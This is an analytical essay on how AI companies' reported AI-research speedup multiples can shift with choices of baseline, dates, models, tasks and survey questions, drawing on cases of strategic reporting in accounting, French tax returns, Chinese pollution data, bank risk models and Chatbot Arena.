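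The gap at zero does not show how companies avoided small losses. Accounting researchers tested whether the main cause was managers adjusting the accounts to inflate profits, and could not confirm it. A later replication with worldwide data, also called *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (2021), found that companies avoided reporting decreases even when they did not seem to be managing their earnings. Some companies may instead have changed how they did business, for example by offering discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* found abnormal patterns in the operations of companies with small profits, and concluded that a deliberate effort to avoid losses explained them better than ordinary business conditions did.

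French companies report their size in two places, which makes it easier to separate what they report from their actual size. At 50 employees, a company has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and have an auditor certify its accounts, among other duties. Many more companies declare 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns. Economists had often taken this to mean that companies stopped hiring to avoid the duties. One group estimated that these duties cost the equivalent of 3.4% of French GDP.

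Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the tax returns with payroll records. They recalculated each company's workforce from the payroll records using the tax form's definition, which is the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. The spike at 49 disappeared in the recalculated numbers. Many companies had grown past the threshold but kept reporting a number below it.

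Headcounts on tax returns were inaccurate for companies of every size, and only 10% to 20% of companies declared the same number as the researchers calculated. But careless counting would not explain why the share of companies that under-reported jumped from about 50% to 70% at exactly 50 employees, where under-reporting became useful. It also would not explain why companies with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to leave out one and companies with 51 were more likely to leave out two, which in both cases brought the declared number to 49.

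In practice, the duties depended on the declared number. About 25% of companies that declared just under 50 employees had a works council the following year, compared with about 60% of those that declared just over 50. This share barely jumped at 50 when the researchers used their own estimate of the full-time workforce, which is closer to the legal definition. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that unions and employees rely on the declared figure because it is often the only public one. Companies willing to have a works council may also be more willing to report honestly, in which case the false headcount did not always enable the others to avoid one.

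The companies that under-reported seem to have changed their reports but not their hiring, since they grew about as fast as similar companies that did not under-report. However, the workforce as the law defines it is hard to calculate, so some companies may have misunderstood their duties. The researchers' count also leaves out agency workers.

The penalties for errors also differed. Errors in payroll records can lead to heavy fines, while a wrong headcount on the tax return brings no tax penalty and inspectors have little reason to check it. In the lying-cost model, *k* was high for the payroll figures and close to zero for the tax return, and the same companies reported the payroll figures much more reliably.

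Officials in Chinese cities had a similar incentive to report clean air. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the air pollution index was 100 or lower, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* by Chen, Jin and colleagues. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring could earn up to 20 points for air quality in an annual assessment that mattered for officials' careers. It got all 20 if more than 85% of days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points, so a city gained from lowering a day's index from 101 to 100 but not from 100 to 80.

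In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) used confidential daily pollution data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. To distinguish false reports from real reductions in pollution, they tested for a sudden break in the distribution at the cut-off. A city can ban cars or close factories near the end of the year, but it cannot control air quality precisely enough to finish just under the cut-off. Real reductions might therefore lead to more days somewhat below the cut-off, but they should not cause a sharp break.

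About half of the cities had such a break in their figures for PM10, a type of particle pollution that was the main reason most cities missed blue-sky days. Ghanem and Zhang found no similar evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which supports their interpretation because most cities would have gained little by misreporting those gases. Suspicious PM10 figures were also more common on clear days with little wind, when residents would find it hard to notice that a reading was too low. The researchers call their results suggestive, since they had no independent measurements and had to assume that unmanipulated readings would vary smoothly.

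Greenstone, He and colleagues did have independent measurements, because China later introduced automatic monitoring on different dates in different places. They compared reported pollution just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported pollution was higher under the automatic system, but satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution. More polluted cities had under-reported more, as one would expect if officials under-reported more when they had a greater need for better numbers. Residents' online searches for face masks tripled after the change, apparently because the old numbers had given them a false sense of security.

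Automation did not permanently end misreporting. China later assigned monitoring to outside firms, and according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, both reported pollution and enforcement against nearby polluters fell after business dealings with those firms.

### Estimates from banks' own risk models

A speedup multiple is harder to check than a headcount or a pollution reading because it depends on a model that experts can dispute. Banking regulators have relied on similarly model-dependent numbers since they began letting banks estimate their own risks.

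Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and they need more of it for riskier loans. Under the older international rules, Basel I, regulators sorted loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights. Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate figures such as the probability that a borrower will default. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. Since every reduction in the estimate helps the bank, researchers had no threshold at which to look for bunching.

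*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares German banks' estimates of default risk with what happened to the individual loans. It found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially the banks that gained most from doing so. In a working-paper version, estimates made for the regulator were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than actual default rates. A bank might, for example, report a 1% chance of default for a group of loans when 2% of them later failed.

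The earliest version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that loans made under the new approach had higher default rates but lower risk weights. Banks charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the extra risk. Innocent causes, such as too little data from bad years, could have made the models wrong, but they would not easily explain why banks with more to gain made larger errors, or why interest rates reflected risk more accurately than the models' estimates did.

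Another method compares banks' estimates for the same borrower, which is possible because several banks often share one large loan. Differences between borrowers therefore cannot explain why the estimates disagree. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital, which gain most from a low figure, reported lower probabilities of default. The effect was larger for risky and opaque loans, where there is more room for judgement, and it remained after they accounted for some banks always being more optimistic than others. In an earlier version, they found differences of up to one percentage point in the average default probability of a whole portfolio.

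Of all these cases, the banks most resemble AI companies. They employed skilled analysts, used complicated methods and had legitimate private information, and supervisors could not easily replace their estimates with a simple count. But researchers could eventually check which borrowers defaulted, whereas nobody will see how fast an AI company would have progressed without AI, so there may never be a definite answer to compare its speedup multiple with. The evidence from interest rates may be easier to reproduce, because an outsider with enough access could compare the multiple a company reports with the one it uses to decide how many chips to buy or researchers to hire.

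### Selective reporting on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have faced a similar temptation to choose among results on Chatbot Arena, although there they wanted a high number. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies can test several versions of a model there before release and publish only one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They could not see those versions' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both plausible candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with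 nine models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the importance of these results. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference could easily be chance. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new users voted on the released model. It also argued that a company that uses the tests to find its best model has made a real improvement.

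The overlap does not refute the criticism, because a lab that chooses its best result benefits from chance. If the margin of about 21 points on the lower-scoring copy is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score, on average, about 22 points above its true score. More votes per version would shrink both the margin and the advantage, which is one reason Arena's estimate can be lower. Nobody outside Meta and Arena can calculate what Meta gained without the scores of the versions it did not release. The blogger Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's response failed to address these unpublished scores.

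Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their experiment is small, but it tests the mechanism directly because a difference in results between identical copies cannot come from a difference in quality.

New votes can correct a lucky leaderboard score if people keep voting after the company has chosen which version to release. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A speedup estimate has no such correction unless someone repeats the analysis with data that did not exist when the company chose its method.

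### Too few reports for a bunching test

The French and Chinese researchers had thousands of reports. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each might report a speedup multiple a few times a year. That would produce far too few reports to reveal an unusual pattern near a trigger.

Suppose eight reports fall close to 2, and an honest report is equally likely to fall on either side. Six or more of the eight would be below 2 about 14% of the time by chance, so that result would be weak evidence of shading. Now suppose shading raises the share below 2 from 50% to 70%. A regulator would need about 37 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four companies reporting twice a year would take more than four years to produce that many, even if every report was close to 2.

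In reality it would take longer. If AI keeps accelerating research, each company's multiple will pass 2 and keep rising, leaving only one or two reports near the trigger. Reports from the same company will also share data and methods, so they provide less information than independent ones. A single figure just under the trigger, such as Anthropic's, is not evidence of bunching.

Shading could be either more or less common among AI companies than in the other cases. It could be less common because journalists, rivals and safety researchers examine every major report from a leading AI company, while hardly anyone checks the headcount on a small French company's tax return. An AI company may also want to impress investors with a high speedup, whereas French companies had little reason to exaggerate their size. But shading could be more common because a speedup is much harder to define than an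 employee, which gives an AI company more defensible answers to choose from.

Published studies probably make manipulation look more common than it is, because researchers tend to study thresholds where they already suspect it. Even at these thresholds, many of those filing reports did not respond to the incentive. About half of the Chinese cities showed no break at the cut-off, and the French threshold raised the share of companies under-reporting by about 20 percentage points. A trigger makes under-reporting more likely, but its existence is not enough to conclude that a particular company has under-reported.

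Some of the other methods could work with very few reports. Plosser and Santos compared estimates of the same borrower's risk from banks with different incentives, and a similar comparison is possible when a company and an outside evaluator both estimate the company's speedup. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to the company's own. This is some evidence against heavy shading, but weaker than the bank evidence because METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

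## Choosing the baseline and the measurement window

To calculate a speedup multiple, an analyst has to choose a baseline pace and a measurement window, the period used to calculate the current pace. Suppose a company's models now gain 30 index points a year. The multiple is 3 if the baseline is 10 points a year and 1.5 if it is 20. A faster baseline lowers the multiple even if the company's research hasn't changed.

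### Historical and counterfactual baselines

A historical baseline is the pace in an earlier period, measured with the same index as the current pace. Outsiders can check it if they have the scores. But a speedup multiple calculated against it also includes the effects of any chips and staff the company has added since then.

Measuring speedup as a multiple of the pace the company would have today without AI excludes those effects. But an analyst has to estimate that counterfactual baseline, for example by extending the trend from before AI was useful.

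The measured speedup depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. Suppose an index rose by 10 points in one year, 12 in the second and 14 in the third, all before AI helped much. An analyst who expects the average pace to continue would predict a rise of 12 points in the fourth year, while one who thinks progress was already picking up would predict 16. If the index actually rises by 30 points, the first analyst gets a speedup of 2.5 times and the second gets 1.9 times.

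Real data often fit more than one trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four measures of AI capability by fitting each curve to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. But several upward-bending curves predicted the later results well, so Epoch could not work out a precise growth rate.

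A counterfactual baseline can be faster or slower than a historical one. A company that has bought many more chips would probably progress faster than before even without AI, which raises the baseline and lowers the multiple. If the easy ideas are running out, the company might progress more slowly without AI than it used to, and the multiple would be higher.

### How Anthropic's baseline changed

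Anthropic has used both kinds of baseline. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a historical one, the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024. The threshold was two years of progress at that rate within one year, measured by the "effective training compute" of the world's most capable model. Effective training compute combines the computing power developers use in training with improvements in how well they use it.

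Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year. It multiplied 4.2-fold growth in computing power by 2.8-fold growth from better algorithms and threefold growth from improvements made after a model's main training. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in a year (35 × 35, rounded down).

The figures for computing power and algorithms came from published research, but Anthropic called the threefold figure for later improvements an informal estimate. If those improvements had only doubled effective compute each year, the baseline would have been about 24-fold instead of 35-fold. A year of 800-fold growth would then have been 2.1 times the baseline pace (log 800 / log 24) instead of 1.9 times (log 800 / log 35). Whether that year crossed the threshold could therefore depend on the informal estimate alone.

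Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, kept the 2018–2024 baseline but no longer mentioned effective compute in the threshold.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the historical baseline with a counterfactual one. The threshold now required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Anthropic described the update as mostly clarification, but said it had made some substantive changes to this threshold to better reflect its underlying intent.

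Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) kept the counterfactual baseline and added the historical one now in force, which is the fastest extended pace of progress without significant AI help. Anthropic explained that discussions had raised the question of whether a company would cross the threshold if its overall progress was steady or slowing but still far faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is for the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. It added that this had been difficult to turn into a working definition.

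Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year without AI help. Progress has since become harder, so they would now gain only 7 without AI, but with AI they still gain 15. Under the April wording, the multiple is about 2.1 (15/7), so the company could cross the threshold. Under the July wording, the company also has to compare its current pace with the old 15, which gives a multiple of 1.

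Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady as long as whatever is slowing progress continues to offset the help from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but the slowdown could be temporary. If a chip shortage was holding the company back, progress might jump when the shortage ended, and the July wording would provide a warning only if the company had expected the jump.

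The table shows how much the baseline can matter for an invented company whose models now gain 27 points a year.

| Anthropic's wording | Baseline | Assumed baseline pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 and February 2026 | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 2.7 |
| April 2026 | Expected pace today without significant AI help | 12 | 2.25 |
| July 2026 | The faster of the April baseline and the fastest extended pace without significant AI help | 15 | 1.8 |

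The April change would have raised the multiple from 2.7 to 3 if the expected pace without AI had been 9 points a year. The July change can only lower the multiple or leave it unchanged, because it uses the faster of two baselines. The July version also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to bring greater acceleration, while the April version required only that it could.

We can't infer from these effects why Anthropic made the changes. The company gave reasons that fit its stated aim, and it published each version with a date and a list of changes. Anyone who has the scores can recalculate the multiple using an older baseline.

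### Where the old pace ends

Analysts often measure acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to capability scores over time and dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. The lines meet at the breakpoint, the date when the baseline ends and the measurement window begins, so moving it can change both slopes.

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview contains an analysis of this kind. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the results for three breakpoints, each at the release of an earlier Claude model.

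| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

If a rule had set a trigger at 2, the same scores would have put the company below it, exactly at it or far above it. The baseline hardly differs between the three rows. Most of the variation comes from the measurement window, which is about six months long with the earliest breakpoint and two months with the latest.

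The pace measured over a short window is very sensitive to errors in a single score. If Mythos Preview's true score was three points lower than its measured score, the error would add about 18 points a year to a pace measured over two months, but only 6 to one measured over six months. Such errors are plausible, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview and so provided little information about its capability.

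*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same results, reads Anthropic's graph as showing a gain of about eight points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That would be about 48 points a year, or three times the old pace rather than 4.3 times. The analysis puts the difference down to a suspected misreading of the graph, but the slope of the fitted line can also differ from the gain between the two models, because the line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's score.

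Anthropic published results both above and below 2, so it was not selecting a convenient breakpoint. It also said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

Choosing the breakpoint by how well the lines fit is one way to keep anyone from picking a convenient date. Epoch AI did this for its public index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best available score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch describes this as an acceleration of about 90%, although the two slopes give about 87%.

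Choosing the breakpoint by fit keeps the analyst from picking a date because of the multiple it produces, but the result is still imprecise. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, the middle 90% of the multiples ranged from 1.3 to 3.1. The breakpoints ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

The industry's rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.9 in April 2024, so the choice of baseline has a large effect on any later comparison. A company now progressing 1.9 times as fast as the industry did after that date would be progressing about 3.6 times as fast as the industry did before it (1.9 × 1.9). Measured against a baseline from April 2022 to October 2025, which includes both periods, the same company would be progressing about 2.6 times as fast.

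This calculation is only an illustration. The 1.9 is METR's main estimate for Anthropic, based on the company's internal index, while the 90% acceleration comes from Epoch's public index of models from many companies. The two indices contain different benchmarks, and their scores are not directly comparable. But METR's baseline began in March 2024, very close to Epoch's breakpoint, so an earlier baseline could well have given METR a much higher multiple.

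The faster baseline has a good argument in its favor. Epoch notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. If people were responsible for these advances, a baseline from before 2024 would give a multiple of almost 2 even for a company that had never used AI in its research. Progress made by people would then bring a trigger meant to detect automated research close to going off.

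The slower baseline is more relevant to a government that wants to know how much less time it has to prepare for new models. Two years of progress at the early pace would take about seven months at 3.6 times that pace, whatever caused the increase.

### Which models count

An AI company's most capable models are often unreleased. Including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz traces the lower figure to the system card for a Haiku model. A company that counts only released models may therefore report a lower number, and it can defend this choice because outsiders can test those models.

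A company that counts internal models also has to choose which ones to include. It may train dozens of experimental versions, many of which it will never finish or release. If it includes them all, it might count one that does very well on benchmarks but is useless for real work. It could instead include only the versions its staff use widely, but then it has to define wide use.

The analyst also has to decide whether to include models that are not the best available. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that Opus 4.7 fell on the older, slower trend. An analysis of all major releases would include Opus 4.7 and find less acceleration than one limited to record-breaking models, which would leave it out because Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

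Leaving out weaker models makes sense if the aim is to track the best AI that exists, because a company can release a small, cheap model at any time without slowing down its research. Including them can also be reasonable, because if a company makes one unusually large model and then returns to its normal sizes, the record-breaking model alone may exaggerate how fast its methods are improving.

Epoch AI tried four ways of preparing its data. It used only record-breaking models, then only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also used the best score available on each day, with and without smoothing the jumps between records. Its broad conclusions held for all four. This is reassuring if the question is whether progress has sped up at all, but small differences between methods could still determine whether a company near a trigger crosses it.

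### Release dates and internal dates

A company can date each model by its public release or by when its own staff began to use it. If the delay between those dates grows, release dates make progress look slower than it was inside the company. A constant delay would move every point on the graph by the same amount, so the choice of date would not matter.

Suppose a company starts using a model internally, and 12 months later starts using another that scores 24 points higher. It releases the earlier model after one month but tests the later one for four months before release. The release dates are therefore 15 months apart, so measuring by release date gives a pace of 19.2 points a year instead of 24. Against a baseline of 10 points a year, the multiple falls from 2.4 to 1.92.

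The longer delay might result from caution rather than an effort to avoid a trigger. Powerful models need more safety testing, and a company may withhold one from the public entirely, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview. In that case, caution lowers the multiple.

Internal dates reflect the research more accurately but are harder to check. "First use" could mean the day one researcher tried an unfinished version or the day every employee got access, and these might be weeks apart. Over a short window, that difference can change the multiple a lot. The public dates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were 61 days apart. If the same improvement had taken 91 days, the multiple would have been about 2.9 instead of about 4.3.

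Mixing the two kinds of date is worse than using either one consistently. If a company dated its older models by release and its newest by first internal use, the newest would appear to have arrived unusually quickly, which would inflate the multiple. The opposite mixture would lower it.

### Observed and expected progress

Any multiple based on past results is somewhat out of date. If a company's true multiple rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.1 over a year, its average for that year is 1.8, which was the true value six months earlier. The company could accurately report 1.8 while its current multiple is above 2. An average over only the last three months would be about 2.0, but that figure might depend on a single new model.

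Model development adds a further delay, because a model released today contains ideas that researchers worked on months ago with the help of weaker AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that the slope reflects the work that went into building the newest model, not how much that model will speed up later research.

Anthropic counts forecasts in its current threshold, as it did in its 2025 one, so an honest company can act before the acceleration appears in its test scores.

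But a forecast requires its own assumptions. Suppose the current multiple is 1.8 and has been rising by 0.6 a year. A company that expects this to continue would forecast 2.1 in six months, while one that expects a shortage of computing power to stop the rise would still forecast 1.8. Both forecasts could be sincere. If the lower forecast proved wrong, it would be hard to show that the company had been unreasonable to make it.

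The company also has to choose how far ahead to look, which Anthropic's definition doesn't specify. With the same steady rise of 0.6 a year, a company at 1.8 would expect to reach 2 in four months. It would be over the threshold if it looked six months ahead, but not three.

### Attribution as a baseline choice

A counterfactual baseline includes every cause of faster progress except AI, so the company has to decide which improvements AI was responsible for.

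Computing power is the hardest cause to separate. Cotra divides capability growth into growth in the computing power used for training and growth in "compute multipliers", which are research advances that get more capability from the same computing power. Take the baseline year in Anthropic's example, with threefold growth in each and ninefold growth overall. Now suppose computing power grows sixfold in a year and algorithms become 15 times as efficient, for 90-fold growth overall. Against the historical baseline, the multiple is

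log 90 / log 9 ≈ 2.05

If the company would have bought the extra chips anyway, they belong in the counterfactual baseline. Without AI, computing power would have grown sixfold and algorithms would have improved threefold as before, which makes 18-fold growth:

log 90 / log 18 ≈ 1.56

Extra chips also let researchers run more experiments. If those experiments alone would have raised algorithmic improvement from threefold to fourfold, the baseline becomes 24-fold and the multiple drops to about 1.42. AI's share shrinks as the company credits more of the gain to computing power.

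The company could also argue the opposite, that some of the growth in computing power was itself due to AI and should come out of the baseline. It may have been able to afford the chips only because customers were paying for AI that AI had helped to build, or AI-written software may have made each chip do more useful work. There is no agreed rule for how far back to trace these causes.

People who agree on AI's share can still calculate different multiples if they use different baselines. In the earlier example, progress was 2.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Adding AI's contribution to the old pace gave a multiple of 1.96. But without AI the current pace would be 1.24 times the old one, and the multiple against that counterfactual baseline is 1.77 (2.2/1.24).

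The choice between the two methods can determine whether a company crosses a regulatory threshold. If AI accounts for 90% of the increase in pace, dividing by the pace without AI gives a speedup of 1.96 instead of 2.08. A rule that applies once progress is double what it would be without AI might therefore not cover a company whose progress has more than doubled, mostly because of AI.

AI's share of the credit for a speedup can also change during the measurement window. Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025 than a year later. If so, a window that starts in late 2025 would give AI a smaller share of the credit than one that starts in mid-2026.

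Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on attribution. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying it was confident that human research was responsible for the gains it could identify. In interviews with Anthropic, the people involved confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

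If that account is correct, the acceleration at Mythos Preview did not count towards the threshold, whichever breakpoint is used. Another possible cause, according to the analysis, is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model. That would also be a reason not to credit AI for the acceleration, though it would make the acceleration more likely to be temporary.

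Under the July 2026 wording, attribution can affect later reports too. If a faster pace lasts for at least three model generations and Anthropic judges that AI did not contribute significantly, that pace becomes the new historical baseline. If the baseline rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, as in the Opus 4.5 row, the company would need to reach 57.6 points a year to double it, instead of 31.

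This is the right result if people caused the faster pace, because the company would have shown that it could progress that quickly without AI. If AI was partly responsible, the mistake hides the present acceleration and makes the next one harder to detect. An honest company could make this mistake, since AI's help often consists of many small contributions that staff may forget or consider unimportant.

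### When a company can influence the baseline or the dates

So far the scores have been fixed, and the company has only chosen how to use them. If it knows in advance which period will be the baseline, or when its progress will be measured, it may also be able to change the scores.

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, did something similar with its electricity use, according to investigators at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In 2007 the Rumford Paper Company joined a programme in New England that paid large customers to take less power from the grid. The grid operator measured each customer's reduction against a baseline from an earlier period.

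The mill normally generated much of its own electricity. The investigators found that it cut back its generator while the operator was setting the baseline, so it bought far more power than usual. It then resumed normal generation and was paid for reductions that had not happened. In a 2013 settlement, the company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million, without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules.

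The baseline was misleading because it came from a period when the mill operated unusually. Checking only the meters would not have revealed the problem, because their readings were accurate throughout.

An AI company cannot now speed up its progress in 2024, so a baseline from the past is safer from this kind of manipulation. But suppose a new law used the year before it took effect as the baseline. A company that normally gained 15 points a year might rush out models it had been holding back and gain 20 that year. If it later gained 36 points a year, its measured speedup would be 1.8 times instead of 2.4.

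Measurement dates can cause a similar problem. Many air-quality monitors in the United States used to take readings only once every six days, on a schedule the government published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% higher on the other five days than on the days with readings.

The weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so it cannot easily explain this pattern. Zou found that the gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal limits, and that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that some local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement. The average gap was small, but even a small gap could matter to a city close to the limit.

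An AI company could lower its score on a capability index much more easily by postponing a release than by slowing its research for a few days. If a regulator counted the models released by 30 June, the company could keep its best model out of that report by releasing it on 1 July. The model would appear in the next report, so the company would gain only a few months, but those months might cover an important product launch or a sale of shares.

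Fixing the dates in advance stops a company from picking a window after it has seen the results, but it also lets the company plan around them. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting internal models from their first use. Postponing a public release would then have no effect, and the company could delay the date that counts only by keeping its best model from its own researchers.

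## Choosing the tasks, the survey and the definition of speedup

Even with the baseline and dates settled, a speedup multiple depends on whose work counts, which tasks they are doing and what "faster" means, so the same working day can produce three different multiples.

Suppose a software engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. With AI, a code change takes one hour instead of five. The engineer still splits the day evenly, so a day that used to produce four documents and four-fifths of a code change now produces four of each.

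With AI, the old day's work would take 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast (8/4.8). Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours, so the engineer is three times as fast (24/8). The ordinary average of the two task speedups, five and one, is also three, and their geometric mean, the square root of 5 × 1, is 2.24.

METR (2026) gives this example in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks. The uplift is 1.67 on old tasks and 3 on new tasks. The uplift in value is 2.24 if a day's output is worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so that each is worth more when there is more of the other. The uplift in value falls between the other two figures as long as people divide their time sensibly. METR warns that it can fall outside that range in practice, for example when people misjudge which tasks AI speeds up.

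An analyst could defend any of the three measures. The old tasks are a list that nobody can change after the fact. The new tasks are what staff actually do, so they are the easiest to ask about. Value is closest to what a safety rule is about, but someone has to judge how much each kind of work is worth. If a rule applied at a labour uplift of 2, this engineer would be below the threshold on old tasks and above it on the other two measures.

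Estimates of uplift on new tasks can be far too high when people take on the work only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call these "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*. One of the two researchers started building personal apps when an AI model became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

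A company can have Cadillac tasks too. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes add four years of saved labour to a measure based on new tasks and nothing to a measure based on old ones. The fixes were presumably worth something, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time.

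### Leaving out tasks and people

Dropping tasks from the sample changes the result even if the definition of speedup stays the same. If a set of tasks took ten hours without AI, and AI makes half of that work five times faster, the whole set now takes six hours. If the company leaves out two of the five hours that AI speeds up, the remaining eight hours of work take 5.6 hours, and the measured speedup falls from 1.67 to 1.43. The company might have a good reason to leave those tasks out. For example, if nobody does them by hand any more, nobody may know how long they would take without AI.

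The choice of people to survey matters just as much. In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, 20 heavy users of AI report an uplift of 5x, 50 report 2x, and 30 light users report 1.2x.

| Who counts | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Everyone, by the mean | 2.36 |
| Everyone, by the median | 2.0 |
| Everyone except heavy users, by the mean | 1.7 |
| Everyone except light users, by the mean | 2.86 |

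The company could leave out heavy users because they are unusual enthusiasts, or light users because they haven't yet learned to use the tools. It could also drop a whole team, perhaps because the team's work is secret or is more product development than research.

Whether a survey uses the mean or the median can matter. According to a thread quoted by LessWrong forum user wunan, the median reported uplift in an earlier Anthropic survey of staff who used AI heavily was 2, while the mean was over 3 because a few people gave very high answers.

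### Four meanings of productivity uplift

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes four things a company might mean by a productivity uplift.

Serial labour acceleration is how many times as fast everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. An acceleration of 4 means AI is as useful as having all staff think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. In the engineer's case, the acceleration equals the uplift in value, 2.24.

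Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to be as productive as it is now. The extra people would have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current staff. A parallel acceleration of 4 is worth much less than a serial one of 4, because extra people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

Current work acceleration is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. It corresponds to the uplift on new tasks, so it is 3 for the engineer. Cadillac tasks inflate this figure.

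The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to convert into a speedup. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. If the work took only as long as the share people still do, 80% would mean a fivefold speedup and 90% a tenfold one. But people also spend time explaining what they want and checking the AI's code. Greenblatt considers AI doing 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

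Survey respondents don't always distinguish these meanings. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on which of three questions METR used. One of the three asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need. METR expected the question about copies to get higher answers, because extra people have to coordinate, but the results did not clearly show this.

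A company could therefore get a figure from 1.4 to 3 by choosing which question to ask. The gap might differ at a leading AI company, since academics and students made up more than a third of METR's sample and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### From staff productivity to overall progress

Greenblatt's formula for converting serial labour acceleration into overall progress has two steps. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve faster by a factor of *L* to the power *a*, where *L* is the labour acceleration. But Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster staff do not change. So

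overall speedup = (2/3) × *L*^*a* + 1/3

Greenblatt's best guess for *a* is 0.55, but he finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Value of *a* | Overall speedup if *L* is 4 | *L* needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

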